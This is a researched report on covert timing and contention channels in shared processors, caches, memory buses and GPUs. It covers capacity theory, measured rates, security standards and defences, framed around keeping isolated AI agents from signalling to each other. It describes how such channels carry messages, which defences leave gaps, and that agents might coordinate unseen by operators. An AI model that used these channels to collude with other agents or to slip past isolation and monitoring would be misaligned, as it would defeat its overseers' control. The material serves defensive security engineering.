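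Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated how much information the timing of jobs can carry through a queue with one server. For a given average service time, the capacity is lowest when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time a job has already taken doesn't help predict how much longer it will need. The capacity is then 1/*e* nats, or about 0.53 bits, per average service time. If jobs take 10 milliseconds on average, the queue can carry at least 53 bits per second, and if they take 10 seconds, at least 0.05. In the exponential case, letting the sender see when its jobs finish doesn't raise the capacity.

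A designer therefore can't close such a channel just by making service times irregular. *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2000) shows that a receiver using one fixed decoding method can reach the rate achievable with exponentially distributed service times on any server with the same average service time, as long as its service times are statistically stable. A server that adds delays to jam the signal lowers the rate but doesn't end communication.

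In an earlier conference paper of the same name, Anantharam and Verdú (1994) considered jobs that also carry data. If each job is a single bit and the queue handles 100 jobs a second, the capacity is more than 100 bits per second, because the sender can also put information into the arrival times. A monitor that read every bit would still miss the information in the timing.

These results assume that the receiver can see the sender's jobs leave. Two isolated users normally can't see each other's jobs and notice only delays to their own. Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017), in *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers*, studied this arrangement for a queue that serves packets in order of arrival, one per time slot. They found a capacity of 0.8114 bits per slot. With 10-millisecond slots, that is 81 bits per second between two users connected only by the queue. A third user adds noise because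 the receiver can't tell whose packets delayed its own.

In round-robin scheduling, users with waiting jobs take turns. Ghassami, Yekkehkhany and Kiyavash (2017), in *A Covert Queueing Channel in Round Robin Schedulers*, calculated a capacity of 0.6942 bits per slot. This matches the figure for the chess program because both channels use signals that last one and two units of time. Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam (2013), in *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers*, credit Millen with proving the same limit for programs that take turns on a processor.

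Gong and colleagues mainly studied side channels and found that a queue served in order of arrival offers no privacy. An attacker who can send enough jobs of their own learns exactly when the other user's jobs arrive. In their example, an attacker sends a small test message through a home router every 10 milliseconds and times the replies. This shows the pattern of someone else's downloads, and the attacker may be able to identify the web page.

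The queueing figures are for ideal conditions, with identical packets, a perfectly regular server, and a sender and receiver who agree on when each slot begins. Servers that run language models process many requests of different lengths together, so 0.8 bits per request would be a poor guess for them. But the calculations show that an ordinary queue can carry a substantial fraction of a bit per job even when the software has no fault.

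### Measuring real systems

To use the formulas, an analyst has to know which signals are possible and how often the receiver misreads them. Nobody knows this in advance for a modern processor, so researchers write a test sender and receiver and run them to measure it.

*Time Protection* (2018), which proposes ways for an operating system to stop timing channels, describes how to quantify a channel by estimating the mutual information between the sender's inputs and the times the receiver measures. The sender repeatedly picks an input from a fixed set, and the receiver records how long one of its own operations takes. In a cache test, for instance, the input might be how much of the cache the sender uses. The researchers treat time as continuous, because treating every reading as a separate category would ignore that 100 and 101 are close together.

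Researchers also draw a channel matrix, a chart of how often each input led to each measured time. If the times look the same for every input, the receiver has learned nothing, but if they shift as the input changes, there may be a channel. *fence.t.s* (2024), which tests a defence on a more recent processor, uses such charts.

The estimate usually comes out above zero even if there is no channel, because in any limited set of measurements some inputs will happen to coincide with slower times. To find how large an estimate chance alone can produce, *Time Protection* repeats the calculation on 100 new datasets in which the times have no relation to the inputs. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) counts a channel as present only if the real estimate exceeds a limit of this kind. Otherwise it describes the result as "consistent with no channel",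 which is weaker than saying that there is none.

Even a small capacity per signal can add up to a significant rate if the sender signals often. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* reports its results in thousandths of a bit per signal. At fifty thousandths of a bit per signal, a sender that managed 1,000 signals a second would have a channel of 50 bits per second.

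An estimate of this kind depends on the sender and receiver used. No analysis of the recorded times could extract more than the mutual information, but a sender that caused clearer differences or a receiver that measured something more revealing might have produced a higher estimate. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) gives an example from tests on six processors. Most of the channels carried several bits per signal, but a few carried only 0.33 to 0.65. The researchers didn't know why, but they suspected that their simple test was a poor match for the rule those processors use to discard old data, and thought a more sophisticated version might reveal a bigger channel.

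A measured rate is a lower bound on the channel's capacity, subject to estimation error. Similarly, if two AI agents fail to communicate through a shared processor, the test has measured only those agents' skill at the time, and a later model may succeed on the same machine.

An analyst who wants an upper bound has to reason about the best possible sender, as Moskowitz and Miller did for the database. *The Rainbow Books* lets developers use engineering estimates to find the most a channel could carry before they add a defence, but requires measurements to test the defence afterwards. A more ambitious approach is to prove that the capacity is zero. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) sets out how to do this for seL4, a small operating system kernel that already had a proof against storage channels. It describes the hardware that affects timing as if it were storage,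 so that the existing kind of proof can cover it.

Even an accurate value for the mutual information can understate the risk, because it is an average. A leak that reveals an entire 128-bit key once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise reveals nothing, has a mutual information of only about 0.13 bits per attempt. Yet it raises an attacker's chance of guessing the key from almost zero to one in a thousand. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) found a significant gap of this general kind in practice, in the decryption times of two implementations of RSA, a common encryption method. The paper concludes that mutual information and capacity are problematic for anyone who needs a real bound on what leaks.

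### Short messages

Capacity is a long-run rate, so it can mislead when the message is short. Moskowitz and Kang showed this with a channel that takes one clock tick to send its first bit and twice as long for each bit after that. The average rate falls towards zero, so the capacity is exactly zero, yet the channel delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. They also imagined a channel that has zero capacity because it sends only noise after its first tick, even though it sends 100 bits perfectly in that tick.

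Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It defines what a system's owner will tolerate by three numbers: the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and the fidelity with which it arrives. They didn't recommend particular values, but expected owners to set stricter ones for more sensitive information. They asked, for example, whether anyone worried about a ten-bit message would care whether it leaked in a second or a week.

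This table shows how long messages of different lengths take to send at three rates. US guidance on secure computers used the two faster rates as thresholds.

| Message | 1 bit per second | 0.1 bits per second | 0.002 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 second | 10 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 64-bit key | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 9 hours |
| 128-bit key | 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 18 hours |
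| Satellite image (2.1 million bits) | 24 days | 8 months | 33 years |

The 64-bit key and the satellite image come from *The Rainbow Books*. In the first example, the key is valid for about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a spy would have it in under 11 minutes and could use it for most of that time, so the guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system. In the other example, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images. The guide treated a channel of 10,000 bits per second as acceptable for that system, because in an hour it would leak fewer than 0.2% of the images and the owner would probably notice.

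A tenfold cut in speed increases the time needed to send the 128-bit key from two minutes to 21. If the system replaces its keys every ten minutes, the key is useless by the time it arrives. A single bit, however, takes only nine seconds longer to send. Even at 0.002 bits per second, an agent that works for several hours could still receive dozens of bits.

Noise protects against short covert messages somewhat better than the channel's capacity suggests, because the efficient codes in Shannon's theorem need long messages. With 40% of signals misread, a long message needs about 34 signals per bit, but a sender with only one bit has to repeat it about 130 times before the receiver can be 99% sure of it. At 100 signals a second, that still takes only 1.3 seconds.

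One bit can matter a great deal if the receiver can already interpret it. It could indicate whether a file exists or which of two plans to follow. Copies of the same model might already have generated the same two plans, so one copy would only have to send the choice between them.

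## How channels are capped or closed

Engineers who find a channel can remove it, slow it down, or leave it open and watch for its use. US computer security policy in the 1980s and 1990s included guidance on when to do each. Most methods developed since then remove or slow channels, but they also make the system slower, require extra hardware or make the system less convenient to use.

### The Orange Book

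In 1985 the US Defense Department issued criteria for secure computers, which became known as the Orange Book. The criteria sorted systems into classes and asked for no covert channel analysis below class B2. Each class kept the requirements of the one before it and added more:

| Class | Channels to search for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage | Measure or estimate each channel's capacity; make use of storage channels auditable |
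| B3 | Storage and timing | Alert an administrator when suspicious events accumulate |
| A1 | Storage and timing | Use formal methods; justify every channel that remains |

None of these classes sets a maximum capacity. The Orange Book's figures come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, its section of advice for developers. The section classes any channel above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally displayed it.

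The guideline accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings. Many slow channels were part of a system's basic design, and slowing them further would also have slowed legitimate users. Auditing did not slow those users, so the guideline recommends that any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds be made auditable wherever possible.

These figures reflect the speed of terminals and the burden of defences, not the harm a leak could do. The 1993 guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books* acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the two lower ones. It recommends setting limits for each system after studying the threat, which is why it treats satellite images and encryption keys differently. The limit also depends on the range of secrets a system holds. A channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a system that holds only Secret and Top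 Secret data, if nothing can leak to anyone without a Secret clearance.

The guide also warns that users can sometimes combine channels. A hundred independent channels of 0.05 bits per second would each fall below the auditing threshold but could together carry 5 bits per second. An operator running thousands of AI agents on the same equipment would therefore need to limit the channels' combined rate as well as the rate of each one.

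### Closing, slowing and auditing

The 1993 guide sets an order of preference based on the Orange Book's figures. Developers should remove channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, and slow those they can't remove to 1 bit per second or less. They should audit any that still exceed 0.1 bits per second, and can ignore the rest.

To close a channel, a designer has to stop users from sharing the resource or divide it into fixed parts. Fixed shares work for memory and disk space, but one user may run out while another's share sits unused. Some divisions slow the system very little. For example, Unix programs can communicate through named objects, and a designer can give each security level its own set of names.

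The connection between processors and memory is harder to divide among users. The guide suggests dividing time instead, so that programs run simultaneously only if they have the same security level. This works well when groups of related programs run together. But if every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors sit idle.

Designers can slow a channel by adding noise or delays. Many systems number new programs in sequence, so a program can tell from a gap in the numbers that another program has started a new one. The guide puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random can make the capacity negligible with almost no effect on performance. Designers can also run dummy programs that change shared values at random, but this removes at most about 75% of a typical channel's capacity and tends to slow the whole system.

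Delays work best on operations that ordinary users rarely trigger. If the "disk full" error on the office disk took an extra second to appear, most people would hardly notice, but two people signalling by filling the disk would run into the delay constantly. The guide recommends letting administrators adjust such delays, partly because the same software may run on faster or slower machines. It advises against delays for channels that depend on everyday operations, because everyone would have to wait.

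Auditing leaves a channel open and relies on the fear of being caught. For this to work, the audit has to detect every use of the channel without raising false alarms. The guide explains why this is difficult:

- The same operation may send a signal, receive one, or have nothing to do with the channel.
- Audit logs at the time recorded the user, the file and the type of event, but not the internal value that carried the signal.
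- Auditors who find that someone used a channel generally can't recover the message, because the sender may have encrypted it.
- Some timing channels operate at such a low level that auditing them is impractical.

The Orange Book required only the ability to audit channels, so an administrator could leave auditing off. Auditing also gives a spy a reason to choose a noisy channel over a faster, cleaner one, because noisy channels are harder to audit correctly. Auditing deters only users who would mind being caught, and an operator can't assume that AI agents would.

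### Current requirements

Current US guidance on covert channels sets no numerical limit on their capacity. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the relevant entry in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. An organisation that adopts the control must look for possible storage channels, timing channels or both, and estimate their maximum capacity. Three optional additions are to test which channels work, reduce capacity to a limit the organisation chooses, and measure capacity while the system is in use.

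SC-31 is not in any of NIST's standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation that follows a baseline without additions doesn't have to do covert channel analysis. According to the accompanying guidance, the analysis is meaningful where information could flow between security domains without permission, as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. AI agents that hold different secrets and are supposed to stay isolated also seem to fit this description, although the guidance doesn't mention them.

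The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, also offer a choice in how to handle covert channels, which the standard calls "illicit information flows". A product's security requirements can include capping these flows, removing some or all of them, or monitoring them.

### Separate hardware

The most reliable way to close the channels in shared hardware is to run the agents on separate machines. They then can't compete for a processor or a cache, although they may still share a network, a package store or a serving system. The main drawback is idle equipment. *Time Protection* dismisses this option for cloud computing because cloud companies depend on keeping their machines busy.

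Partial separation costs less than full separation. A modern processor has several cores that can each run a program, and some cores can run two at once through a feature called hyperthreading. Those two programs share too much of the core for an operating system to keep them apart, so *Time Protection* assumes that a cloud operator either turns hyperthreading off or gives the whole core to one customer.

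Operators can also divide some graphics processors (GPUs) into hardware partitions. In *PolicySniff* (2026), a program that shared a GPU with an AI agent could infer the state of the agent's decision-making policy from timing, but a program in a neighbouring partition of the same GPU detected no activity. This result covers a channel that arises when programs take turns on a GPU, and the paper recommends separate checks for other timing and power signals.

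### Partitioning and flushing

When programs have to share a processor, an operating system can divide the shared components between them or clear ("flush") the components between turns. In *Time Protection*, Ge and colleagues combined both methods in the seL4 kernel. Flushing works only for components that programs use in turns, so the kernel has to divide any cache that several cores use at once.

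The kernel divides a cache by page colouring. Part of an item's memory address determines where in the cache the item can go. Memory is split into pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and pages that map to the same part of the cache have the same "colour". If two programs' pages share no colours, neither program can push the other's data out of the cache.

A cache of size *S* has *S* / (*w* × *P*) colours, where *P* is the page size and *w* is the number of places where the cache can hold any given item. The Intel processor in the tests had 4-kilobyte pages and a 256-kilobyte second-level cache with *w* = 8, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. Its 32-kilobyte first-level data cache had the same *w* and therefore only one colour, so the kernel couldn't divide it.

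The kernel instead flushes the first-level caches and the core's other small memories whenever it switches between isolated programs. This creates another timing channel, because flushing takes longer if the previous program changed more data. On an Arm processor, this channel carried 1.4 bits per signal. The kernel closes it by waiting until a fixed time has passed, about 60 microseconds in the tests, before it starts the next program.

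The kernel is another shared resource. In one test, two programs with differently coloured memory still communicated at 395 bits per second, because their calls to the kernel left traces in the cache. Giving each program its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006. Ge and colleagues also closed a channel in which one program set a timer to interrupt another.

The table shows their results for programs taking turns on one core of the Intel processor, in thousandths of a bit per signal. The last column gives the largest estimate that chance alone would explain.

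| Component | Unprotected | Protected | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Address-translation memory | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only the second-level cache still had a sizeable channel. The researchers attributed the leak to the prefetcher, which loads data that it predicts a program will need. Turning the data prefetcher off reduced the leak from 50.5 thousandths of a bit to 6.4. If a sender could signal every 2 milliseconds, as in the kernel test, the original leak would amount to about 25 bits per second, well above the 1 bit per second that the Orange Book usually accepted.

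With the protection, switching between programs on the Intel processor took about 30 microseconds, compared with less than 1 without it and 271 if the kernel flushed every cache. These switches usually happen only every 10 to 100 milliseconds, so the effect on overall speed was small. Full protection slowed the worst-affected Intel test program by 5.5% when it had half the cache, and by 0.4% when it had three quarters. One program on the Arm processor ran 2% faster because another program could no longer disturb its part of the cache.

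The main weakness is the connection between the cores and memory. *Time Protection* says that preventing programs from signalling through it was probably impossible with the hardware then available. Intel's hardware can limit each core's share of the bandwidth, but the limits are too approximate to stop a covert channel. To confine a program completely, the design therefore lets only one security domain run at a time.

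On cloud servers, virtual machines belonging to different customers run simultaneously. Ge and colleagues tried to stop only side channels there, because they considered covert channels impossible to prevent between virtual machines that can communicate with the outside world. AI agents in separate virtual machines on one server often have such outside access, so these results give little reason to think that time protection would stop them from signalling to each other.

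### Better hardware and unfinished proofs

Flushing works better if the processor is designed for it. The Intel chip had no instruction for clearing only its first-level caches, so the seL4 kernel had to overwrite them, relying on guesses about undocumented hardware. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* proposes a dedicated instruction, fence.t, for RISC-V processors. The instruction clears the parts of the core that could carry a signal and makes the switching time independent of what ran before. It reduced performance by about 2% on a simple processor. *fence.t.s* adapts the idea to a more complex processor, where the reduction was 1.0%.

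The seL4 researchers' project page, also called *Time Protection*, says that complete time protection is not possible on present hardware and that a RISC-V group is considering adding fence.t to the standard. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* notes that some vulnerability remained even in a version of seL4 that supported only complete separation between programs.

Another drawback of page colouring is that programs with different colours can't share memory pages. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (2026) proposes cache hardware that isolates programs but still lets them share data that both can change. The hardware divides the cache's index between programs and makes certain lookups take the same time whatever the other program has done. In simulations with 96 combinations of settings, a channel based on the state of shared data carried at most 0.00006 bits per memory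 access. At that rate, a sender and receiver that could use the channel a million times a second would transmit about 60 bits per second.

The proof that seL4 prevents timing channels is also unfinished. According to *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), the original plan was to record every memory address the kernel touches and prove that those addresses belong to the right program. But many existing proofs about seL4 relied on certain operations changing nothing, and those operations now changed the record. More than 685 breakages remained even after the team had fixed others. The talk's abstract (seL4 Summit, 2026) describes "a crucial rethink" of the approach and reports new ways for isolated programs to exchange permitted messages while time protection stays in place.

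### Coarse and random clocks

A timing channel needs a receiver that can measure time, so an operating system can try to make its clocks less useful. Hu (1991) proposed "fuzzy time", which *The Rainbow Books* describes as a method in which programs see only a virtual time linked to their own activity, and the kernel randomises how that virtual time relates to real time. This slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6%, so the guide describes it as practical even where performance matters.

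A less accurate clock usually slows a channel without closing it, because the sender can use longer delays or repeat a signal until the noise averages out. Moskowitz and Miller's result implies that a noiseless channel could still carry almost 10 bits per second if the receiver's clock ticked only every tenth of a second.

The receiver may also find another clock. A program can estimate time by counting how many times it repeats a simple task, and an agent with internet access can get the time from an outside server. *Time Protection* concludes that denying attackers access to real time is infeasible except in extremely constrained settings. A text-only AI instance might be in such a setting.

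Some systems go further and provide only virtual time. *Time Protection* mentions Determinator, which does this for cloud computing. It also describes StopWatch, which runs three copies of a system and reports each outside event at the median of the times the copies give. If a neighbour delays only one copy, the median changes little. StopWatch is effective but greatly reduces performance.

### Output on a schedule

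A designer can also control when results leave a system, whatever caused the delays inside it. Kang and Moskowitz (1993) applied this idea in the Pump, a device they designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The Pump passes messages from a less secret computer to a more secret one. The sender needs an acknowledgement of each message to know that it arrived and when to send the next. But if the more secret computer sends acknowledgements directly, it can leak information by varying how long they take.

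The Pump stores each message and acknowledges it after a random delay. The average delay follows the recent speed of the receiver, which is the more secret computer, so the sender doesn't send messages faster than the receiver can handle. The receiver can still influence this average, which leaves a slow, noisy channel back to the sender. The operator can slow the channel further by averaging over more messages, but the Pump then adapts more slowly to real changes in speed.

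Predictive mitigation, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers introduced in 2010, limits the total leak. A program called a mitigator holds each result until a predicted release time. As long as every result is ready on time, an observer learns nothing from the timing. If a result is late, the prediction fails and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

Suppose that the mitigator doubles the interval between results after each failure, and let *T* be the total running time, measured in multiples of the first interval. The first failure takes at least one unit of time, the second at least two more, and the third at least four more. *N* failures therefore take at least

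1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*N* − 1) = 2^*N* − 1

units, so there can be at most log₂(*T* + 1) failures. Each one can happen at up to *T* different times or not at all, so it conveys at most log₂(*T* + 1) bits. The total leak is therefore at most

(log₂(*T* + 1))² bits.

With a first interval of 10 milliseconds, this limit compares with a steady channel of 1 bit per second as follows:

| Running time | Limit with predictive mitigation | Channel of 1 bit per second |
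|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 44 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 hour | 341 bits | 3,600 bits |
| 1 day | 531 bits | 86,400 bits |
| 10 days | 695 bits | 864,000 bits |

Predictive mitigation is therefore much better at preventing long leaks than short ones. In the first second, the limit is high enough to allow a short message between two agents. Failures also slow the system for everyone who uses its results, so a sender can do damage by deliberately causing them, even if it conveys little. More elaborate versions can speed up again, but their limit is weaker.

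Under the strictest schedule, a system releases the same amount of data at fixed times and fills any gaps with dummy data, so the timing and amount of its output reveal nothing. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* applies this to what AI agents send out. Rounding release times and adding random variation still left a measurable leak, while constant-rate release closed the timing channel. The paper cites earlier research that reached a similar conclusion about lower-overhead defences, including random delays and adaptive padding.

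Constant timing can make a system much slower because every step has to take as long as the slowest. *PolicySniff* tested this defence on a reprogrammable chip by giving every step a time slot of the same length. Programs that had been able to infer the agent's state could no longer do so, but the chip needed 108% more active cycles.

Releasing traffic at fixed times still leaves a channel if the sender can choose how much goes out each time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers an AI data centre whose operator might try to hide signals in outgoing traffic. A device at the boundary releases the traffic in 10-millisecond windows. On a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, each window has room for about 625,000 small packets, so the number of packets alone can convey about 19 bits per window, or about 1,900 bits per second. This is 19 times the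 Orange Book's "high" threshold.

The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information. The paper proposes fixing the number of packets per connection in each window and letting the inspecting party set the order of the connections. The operator can then signal through the timing of traffic only by opening or closing a connection, which substantially reduces the channel's capacity.

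### Applying the methods to AI agents

*AgenticOS* combines several of these methods in an operating system for AI agents. Its kernel gives agents fixed slices of processor time to make signals through scheduling harder. For the channels that remain in an agent's requests and outputs, it proposes four measures:

- The system collects requests to the outside world and sends them in fixed time windows.
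- It sends output in blocks of a fixed size and fills incomplete blocks with random data.
- In sensitive settings, outputs must follow a template or choose from a list of permitted values.
- Limits on the rate of requests and on each agent's budget restrict how much any remaining channel can carry.

The measures in *AgenticOS* are meant to shrink covert channels, not remove them. The paper presents a conceptual design, with no implementation or measurements. It doesn't give any channel's capacity before or after these measures, or specify what capacity would be low enough.

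The time windows would hide the exact time of each request, but an observer might still see how many requests an agent made and in what order. Ten different requests can go out in about 3.6 million orders, so their order alone could convey almost 22 bits. Sending requests in a fixed order, as in the data centre design, would prevent this. *AgenticOS* also includes a function that gives agents the trusted time. Each agent gets only the functions declared for its task, so an operator could leave this one out for agents that don't need it.

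These measures would make agents slower and less convenient to use. According to the paper, requests would likely take longer than ordinary system calls because they pass through several layers, and waiting for fixed windows may add further delay. Existing software would also need changes to run in the restricted environment.

Templates give the clearest cap because an operator can count the choices. If an agent can return only one of eight values, each answer carries at most three bits. At one answer a minute, with the timing fixed, that is at most 0.05 bits per second, which is below the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. An agent that writes a summary in its own words has far more choices, and restricting them enough to reach a similar cap would remove most of the summary's content.

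## Contention for shared processors, memory and accelerators

Researchers have built covert channels through many of the hardware components that programs share, and measured several of them on commercial clouds. The rates range from one bit every half hour to 44 million bits per second. All these channels depend on contention, in which one program's use of a component slows another program that needs it.

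### Why neighbours slow each other down

A processor cache is small, so when one program loads data into it, it often pushes out another program's data. The other program then has to fetch that data from main memory, which takes longer. In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues timed a fixed set of memory accesses on a desktop processor. The set usually took 120 to 240 processor cycles if the data was still in the cache, and 380 to 800 if it was not.

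Disks, processors and the memory bus (which connects processors to main memory) behave more like queues, so a program that uses one of them heavily makes other programs wait longer for it.

Virtual machines don't prevent this contention. The hypervisor, the software that runs them, gives each one its own portion of memory, but they normally share the caches and the bus, so the speed of one still depends on what the others are doing. The hypervisor could divide or clear some components, as time protection does, or reserve capacity for each customer, but reserved capacity often sits idle.

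### Virtual machines in the cloud

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) tested whether a customer of Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines, could get one onto the same physical machine as a chosen target. This is called co-residence. When they launched 20 virtual machines, at least one was co-resident with the target about 40% of the time. To check that two virtual machines were co-resident, they sent five-bit messages between them through the disk, and 60 of 62 arrived without error.

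They then measured three covert channels. The cache carried about 0.2 bits per second, the memory bus 0.006 and the disk 0.0005, although they did not try to speed up the last two. At these rates, sending a 128-bit key would take 11 minutes through the cache and three days through the disk.

Ristenpart and colleagues did not consider the cache channel a major threat to most cloud customers, because two cooperating programs could usually communicate over the network. They warned that such channels become significant when a sandbox or similar mechanism is meant to prevent communication. This is the situation of AI agents that an operator wants to keep from communicating.

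*Whispers in the Hyper-space* (Wu, Xu and Wang, 2012) reports that the low rates led many people to conclude that covert channels could do little harm in the cloud. It traces the cache channel's slowness to three problems: a virtual machine can't tell exactly which part of the cache its data will occupy, other virtual machines may run at the wrong moment, and the hypervisor may move the sender and receiver to cores that share no cache. A memory bus channel largely avoids these problems because congestion on the bus slows the whole machine.

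Wu and colleagues sent data between two virtual machines on their own server at 747 bits per second, with an error rate of 0.09%. On EC2 they started at 344 bits per second with an error rate of 0.39%. The channel got slightly worse after the first 12 to 15 transmissions, and after another five to eight the errors became too frequent to correct. They believed both virtual machines had used up their allowance of processor time, so the hypervisor kept interrupting them. Sending more slowly and with more redundancy lowered the error rate to 0.75% at 108 bits per second, a speed just above the level that the Orange Book called "high".

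This channel persisted on newer hardware. The laboratory server came from a generation of machines without a single shared memory bus, but its processors still had to wait for one another during certain operations.

Covert channels also work between much smaller units than a rented virtual machine. AWS Lambda runs short pieces of code, called lambdas, on demand, and customers may launch thousands at a time. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Covert Cloud Communication with Lambdas* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study that found hundreds of separate channels, each carrying about 200 bits per second, for every 1,000 lambdas. Two hundred such channels would together carry 40,000 bits per second. An operator who creates thousands of sandboxes for AI agents might face a similar combined rate.

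Maurice and colleagues showed that a cache channel could carry far more data than early measurements suggested. They transferred 9 megabytes of image data between two virtual machines on EC2 at 362,000 bits per second, without any errors. With a third virtual machine under extreme load, the rate fell only to 274,000 bits per second. The channel was reliable enough to support a remote login session, which even a tiny error rate would have broken.

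That is about 1.8 million times the rate that Ristenpart and colleagues measured through a cache on the same cloud service. The hardware had changed, so better methods may not explain the whole increase. Even so, the 2009 figure would have been a serious underestimate of the cache's limit.

### Graphics processors

AI companies run large models on GPUs, which contain many similar processing blocks that work in parallel. Each block can carry its own covert channel, so the combined data rate can be very high.

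Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh (2017), in *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs*, tested covert channels on three Nvidia GPUs. Their fastest channel used a small cache in each of the 15 processing blocks of a Tesla K40C and carried 4.25 million bits per second without errors. A channel based on contention for arithmetic units on the same GPU carried 1.2 million bits per second. The sender and receiver could prevent other programs from disturbing the cache channel by claiming enough of the GPU to keep them out.

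These tests had favourable conditions, because the researchers assumed that the sender and receiver could both get onto the same GPU and ran them as parallel streams of work, not in separate virtual machines. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) comes closer to a real security boundary, because its sender and receiver were separate processes. They communicated through the unit that handles memory requests in each block of the GPU. The channel carried 20 million bits per second on a V100, 27 million on the newer A100 and 44 million on the H100, with an error rate below 1%. The increase comes partly from newer GPUs having more blocks and partly from each block of the H100 signalling faster.

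Giving each program its own GPU does not necessarily separate the programs, because large AI systems connect GPUs to exchange data quickly. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) studied covert and side channels in such a system. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) measured a channel through NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. It carried 45,500 bits per second between programs on two V100s, with an error rate of 3.22%.

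In a larger study, *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) built a timing channel that carried 70,590 bits per second with 4.78% errors on Google's cloud, and 60,710 with 1.86% errors on a local server. In both cases the sender and receiver were inside one virtual machine or one system. The channel did not work between separate virtual machines with physically connected GPUs, because one machine could not slow the other's traffic. A side channel remained, however, because counters meant for tuning performance recorded the other machine's traffic. The researchers used these counters to identify which animated character the other machine was rendering, scoring above 88% on a standard measure of accuracy.

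GPUs can also affect each other through the memory of the computer that hosts them. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports transmission at 20 to 50 bits per second between GPUs in one server, with at most 2% errors. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong. If the errors were random, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of 56 bits per second at that speed, compared with 48 at 50 bits per second, where 0.5% of the bits were wrong. Signalling faster would therefore have gained little with this sender and receiver. At 20 bits per second, the channel would carry a 128-bit key in about six seconds.

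To use these GPU channels, an AI agent would need permission to run its own code on a GPU, which an operator might grant for machine-learning research. It isn't enough that the instance's model runs on a GPU, because the serving system controls which programs the GPU runs, and a text-only instance can't time them.

The measured rates in the table are not strictly comparable, because some count only data that arrived after error correction and others count every bit sent. The last column lists the researchers' proposals and the simplest ways to stop sharing the component.

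| Source | Shared resource | Environment | Bits per second | Errors | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Processor cache | EC2 | 0.2 | Not given | Avoid co-residence |
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Memory bus | EC2 | 0.006 | Not given | Avoid co-residence |
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Disk | EC2 | 0.0005 | Not given | Avoid co-residence |
| Wu and colleagues | Memory bus | Laboratory virtual machines | 747 | 0.09% | Dedicated machines; monitor the bus |
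| Wu and colleagues | Memory bus | EC2 | 108 | 0.75% | Dedicated machines; monitor the bus |
| It Will Never Work in Theory | Memory bus | AWS Lambda | About 200 per channel | Not given | Avoid co-residence |
| Maurice and colleagues | Processor cache | EC2, dedicated host | 362,000 | 0% | Divide the cache or use separate machines |
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Caches in one GPU | Laboratory K40C | 4,250,000 | 0% | Divide the GPU or its time |
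| *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* | Load/store units in one GPU | Two processes on an H100 | 44,000,000 | Below 1% | One program per GPU |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | NVLink | Two V100s | 45,500 | 3.22% | No shared links |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | NVLink | V100s on Google's cloud | 70,590 | 4.78% | Coarser clocks; no shared links |
| *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* | Host memory | GPUs in one server | 20–50 | 0–2% | Separate servers |

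People built all these channels, whereas OpenAI's cache test of October 2026 gave a similar task to AI agents.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Most of these channels need the sender and receiver to be on the same machine, which is often the hardest condition to meet. Among four groups of 40 virtual machines on EC2, Wu and colleagues found two pairs that shared a physical machine. Maurice and colleagues avoided this problem by renting an entire physical host, so their result shows how fast a channel can run but not how easily strangers could set one up. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) calls getting onto the same machine "non-trivial", but cites a 2015 study that found it possible on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

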